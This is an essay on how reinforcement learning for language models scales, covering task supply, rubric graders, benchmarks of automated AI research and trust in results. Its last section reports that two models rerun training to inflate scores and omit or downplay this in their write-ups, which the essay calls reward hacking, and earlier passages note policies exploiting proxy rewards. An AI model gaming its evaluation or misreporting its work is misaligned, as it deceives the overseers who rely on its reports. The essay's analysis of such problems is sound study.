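OpenAI's models are the best public demonstration of how much reinforcement learning can improve a model. Kourabi and Patel report that OpenAI built o1, o3 and the GPT-5 series on the same pretrained model, GPT-4o, so 18 months of improvement came from later stages of training. But OpenAI also bought and made new tasks throughout that period, so the effect of more compute can't be separated from the effect of new tasks.

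Performance flattens in published experiments that keep the tasks fixed, such as Chen and colleagues' repeated passes through the same mathematics problems. New tasks don't always help. In ByteDance's experiments, extra prompts were useful only when the researchers discarded all but the lowest-scoring ones.

Some flattening is inevitable, because a policy learns little from tasks it nearly always solves. Suppose it starts at a 50% success rate and each pass through the tasks halves its failures. With groups of eight rollouts, the share of groups that contain both right and wrong answers falls as follows:

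| Passes completed | Success rate | Groups with mixed results |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 99% |
| 1 | 75% | 90% |
| 2 | 87.5% | 66% |
| 3 | 93.8% | 40% |
| 4 | 96.9% | 22% |

Every pass uses about the same amount of compute, so by the fifth pass a useful group takes more than four times as much compute as at the start.

*EnvHarness* (2026), from Google Cloud AI Research and two American universities, tries to keep environments useful after a policy has mastered them. It wraps an environment in software that modifies the tasks to target a particular agent's weaknesses, without changing the environment's own code. People still have to build the original environment, but not a replacement each time the policy improves.

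A flattening curve doesn't prove that tasks have run out. Ord's estimate of how reinforcement learning scales implies steeply diminishing returns to compute, which could flatten the curve even with unlimited tasks. The leading developers haven't published experiments that separate the two causes at their current training scale.

### Are fields with good graders pulling ahead?

The evidence for uneven progress is stronger. AI research is a useful example because it includes both programming that tests can check and open-ended questions that they can't.

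*Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (July 2026) describes a test in which agents had six days and thousands of dollars of compute to work on the central question of an unpublished paper, whose authors graded the results. In *We tried to automate Epoch*, Hong, Burnham and Bye (2026) gave models work that Epoch AI's staff do regularly, such as graphic design and planning research projects, and graded the output by the standards they apply to people.

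*Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen and Bye, 2026) describes Epoch AI's InnovationEval, which tests whether models can invent a training method. Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol each had 3,000 GPU-hours and no internet access. Owen and Bye compared the models' results with a method from a recent paper that neither model had seen. In that method, a model learns from its own earlier mistakes.

| Work | What decides success | Result |
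|---|---|---|
| Famous conjectures | A proof checker | Several proved in autumn 2026 |
| Epoch AI's office work | A rubric | 65% on average for the two best models |
| Two unpublished AI papers | The papers' authors | All the engineering done, no substantial progress on the questions |
| A new training method | Measured performance | At best 15% of the human method's gain |

The 15% result came from GPT-5.6 Sol. The figure is 35% on a generous reading, but the model's method slowed training, and part of the gain came from something the task's rules didn't allow. Fable 5's method achieved nothing. Newer models that had probably read the paper in training also failed to match the paper's result. GPT-6 Astra got the highest score by partly rebuilding the published method from memory, while Fable 5.1 tried to implement it and gave up after several disappointing experiments.

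*AI agents can't yet do open-ended AI research*, an essay on the unpublished-paper test, argues that forecasts of self-improving AI rely too heavily on benchmarks of narrow, verifiable tasks. The table supports that, but it doesn't show that a lack of good graders caused the gap, because a program can grade InnovationEval well by measuring whether a training method improves a model.

The task is hard to learn from because each attempt takes so much computing and success is rare. A group of eight attempts at 3,000 hours each would take 24,000 hours of computing, and all eight would probably fail. The same kind of research goes much better in *TasteVal*, where a coding agent does the engineering and each problem is fixed in advance. The length of the task and the number of things that can go wrong seem to matter at least as much as whether anyone can grade the result.

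Models also improve in fields without answer keys, though progress there is apparently slower or harder to demonstrate. In Epoch AI's first attempt to automate one of its researchers' jobs, the models failed every task. But Paper Instruments' *Ultramarine 1 Flash* (2026) describes reinforcement learning on work in finance, law, consulting and operations that raised an already strong open model's scores on six benchmarks by 4.1 points on average. The gain is modest, and Paper Instruments ran the evaluation itself.

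### Karpathy's doubt, two years on

In August 2024, Andrej Karpathy, a founding member of OpenAI, called the reward model "just a vibe check" (quoted in Willison, 2024). He argued that it measures what looks good to people and that a policy soon learns to game it. He added that nobody had convincingly shown real reinforcement learning on a language model in an open domain at scale. The rules of a game define winning, and Karpathy asked what the equivalent would be for summarising an article, telling a joke, answering a vague question about installing software or rewriting Java code in Python.

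The Java example is now easy to check, because a developer can run both programs on the same inputs and compare the results. Environments built from existing software use much the same check. For the other three examples, rubrics and model judges have made longer training possible, as they did for short stories in Motwani and colleagues' work.

Whether that answers Karpathy depends on what counts as a real reward. His remark no longer describes practice, since developers now train on open-ended work at scale. But a model's rating of a joke is still a proxy for what people find funny, and policies still learn to exploit such proxies. Nobody has found a reward for jokes that is as objective as winning is for games. Developers have made progress mostly by building better proxies and replacing them before exploitation makes them useless.

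### How much of the work do models already do?

If models could write their own tasks and rubrics, a shortage of human experts would matter much less. In programming, much of this work is already automated. Kourabi and Patel describe one public pipeline that turned 450,000 pull requests into 21,336 tasks. DeepSeek used 24,667 coding tasks from GitHub to train its V3.2 model. Demand for code to turn into tasks is so high that some buyers, Kourabi and Patel believe, acquire defunct start-ups just for their private code.

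Rubric writing was less automated. In January 2026, Kourabi and Patel reported that people still wrote most rubrics and that the leading developers concentrated on human-made data, although some suppliers were trying to have models write rubrics.

Paper Instruments did so nine months later, and explains why it rejected the alternatives. Tasks taken from real users have unstated assumptions. For example, a user who asks for the profit margins of the top ten medical technology companies may mean the top ten by revenue, and a rubric based on that user's preference would penalise a good answer that ranked them by market value. Experts can write clearer tasks, but writing them well by hand is expensive, and the experts' rubrics can still exclude good answers.

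The company's own method depends on wording each criterion precisely. In its worked example, a board memo should separate what the board can approve now from what lawyers must clear first. A criterion that requires a particular phrase and order rejects two of three complete answers, while one that requires only "a useful forecast update" also accepts three incomplete answers. Models can apparently learn to write criteria between these extremes, though people decided what a good criterion looks like and chose the subjects.

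The leading developers don't seem to have published how much of this work their models do. Mercor's sales of human expertise grew quickly in the first half of 2026, so models had not replaced the experts by then. The developers may be using experts and models together to make more tasks than either could alone.

In September 2026, Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* proposed tracking how much research and development AI performs, how well people oversee its actions and how the company divides its compute. Anthropic estimated that Claude led 26% of the company's AI research and development in August, up from under 1% in February. That estimate covers AI research as a whole, including making environments. Anthropic's own models supplied the ratings behind it, and people supervised the work.

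That can be consistent with InnovationEval, because the two measure different things. Epoch AI lists over sixty jobs within AI research and hopes to track how far AI has automated each one. A model could lead a quarter of the work by taking on the more routine jobs and still be unable to invent a training method alone. METR's findings fit this reading. According to Globaia's summary, the speed-up at Anthropic comes mainly from AI helping researchers, and AI can't yet make highly significant contributions of its own to the most important parts of training.

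### What runs out first?

One argument that rewards are the main constraint is that pretraining could draw on the whole internet, while most tasks for reinforcement learning have to be built from scratch. Kourabi and Patel believe that access to good environments played a huge part in improving two Chinese models, Kimi K2 Thinking and GLM-4.6. They also estimate that Google used less than 5% as much compute for post-training Gemini 2.5 Pro as for pretraining it, and that Qwen's developers used around 5%. Either company could have doubled its reinforcement learning by moving a small share of its compute, so something other than compute was holding it back. That may have been a lack of tasks, but it could equally have been inexperience or other priorities.

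Beren Millidge, chief technology officer of the AI company Zyphra, discussed where a lasting shortage might lead in *AI researchers debate how close we are to recursive self-improvement*, hosted by Patel (2026). Millidge imagined models that become extremely good at whatever people put into a benchmark or an environment but never fully carry that skill over to the real world. Millidge thinks this is unlikely because reinforcement learning already produces some of this transfer. Developers need good graders in every field unless practice in one field improves many others, in which case they need them in only some.

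Others think developers can afford the rewards, since environments are cheap compared with compute. In September 2025, some people went further and argued that developers had been training on poor environments, so progress would speed up sharply once they bought good ones.

ryan_greenblatt replied that better environments were already part of the trend. Progress in AI looks steady because many separate advances add up, and each feels like a breakthrough to the people working on it. Better environments had probably driven much of the progress of the previous year, and without further improvements of that kind, progress would have slowed down. Even if developers had neglected environments until recently, they had been spending that effort on something nearly as useful. A leap would require environments to be a much better investment than anything else, and ryan_greenblatt saw little public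 evidence of that.

The prediction of steady progress now looks wrong. METR estimates that Anthropic's pace roughly doubled from the month after the essay appeared. Mowshowitz reports that ryan_greenblatt had expected a speed-up of only 1.15 to 1.3 times for 2026. But the argument about environments may still be right. METR guesses that AI's help accounts for about 80% of the current acceleration, while other factors probably played a large part in late 2025. Better environments could be one of those factors, and AI could also have contributed by helping to build them. The published evidence doesn't separate these effects.

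ryan_greenblatt also considered whether models would soon build good environments themselves. A new class of environments takes an engineer perhaps a few days, so a model might need to complete 24-hour tasks at least 80% of the time. In 2025 that seemed about three years away. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* reports METR's finding that Claude Mythos Preview could work for at least 16 hours, although METR's usual measure requires success only half the time. The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code* puts the doubling time for such task lengths at about four months. If the length at 80% reliability were 3 hours, it would reach 24 hours in a year.

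Even then, the supply of environments might grow only gradually. ryan_greenblatt expected models to help people build mediocre environments long before they could build good ones alone. Experts could also remain a bottleneck. If a fifth of the work on each task still needed an expert, and models did the rest instantly, the same experts could produce only five times as many tasks.

At least on long tasks, a lack of compute or of successful attempts may limit progress before a lack of rewards does. InnovationEval already had a grader and a clear goal, and more answer keys would not have helped. Attempts that used less compute would have helped, as would easier problems that teach the missing skills. In a field such as law, an attempt takes far less compute and models rarely fail completely, so the quality of the rubric is more likely to determine how much they learn. The bottleneck probably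 differs between fields, and a developer who removes one will soon run into another.

Some forecasters expect models to take over most of this work soon. Mowshowitz quotes Benjamin Todd's extrapolation of Anthropic's figures, in which Claude leads the company's research by mid-2027 and may come close to automating it by the end of the year. The extrapolation assumes that the remaining jobs will be automated as quickly as the earlier ones were. InnovationEval is a reason to doubt that assumption because it tests the kind of work that would have to be automated last, but it covers only one problem. Owen and Bye also note that recent models score far better than models from a year earlier would have.

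### A limit on trust

Reinforcement learning needs a reward for each rollout, but training can proceed without anyone knowing whether the reward is correct. A developer can therefore keep training on tasks that no expert can judge, and the policy may become much more capable. In that case, the dependence limits how far anyone can rely on the policy's work.

In InnovationEval, for example, Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol were struggling to make progress, so they repeated nearly identical training runs until random variation produced a better score. Their transcripts show that they recognised this would inflate the results. Fable 5 said the reruns were "purely to fish for better checkpoints", but its final write-up mentioned them only in passing, and GPT-5.6 Sol's write-up left them out. Owen and Bye think this was probably reward hacking, though they can't tell how much was deliberate. They found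 the problem because they checked every result themselves.

Such checking can cancel out much of the benefit of a fast model. Suppose a fifth of a model's research results are sound, and checking one takes a researcher a day. Each sound result then takes five days of checking, whether the model produces 100 results a week or 10,000. The Decoder reports a similar problem at Anthropic, where human code review has become a bottleneck. John Schulman, who led the work on human feedback behind ChatGPT and is now at Thinking Machines, said in Patel's discussion that models that can't check themselves well enough hold research back even when they write far more code than a person.

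Yang and colleagues recommend measuring the policy's ability, the accuracy of the feedback and the quality of the tasks separately. When all three change together, the policy and its graders can adapt to one another in ways that hide over-optimisation. Detecting it requires tasks and graders that were not used in training.

Evaluation tasks hard enough for the strongest models are becoming scarce too. METR described Mythos Preview as at the upper end of what it could measure without new tasks. A developer can still make progress by training on doubtful rewards, but an evaluator who uses doubtful graders learns little about whether the model is safe to rely on. The need for trustworthy human judgement or an independent check may therefore become a hard limit for evaluators sooner than for developers.
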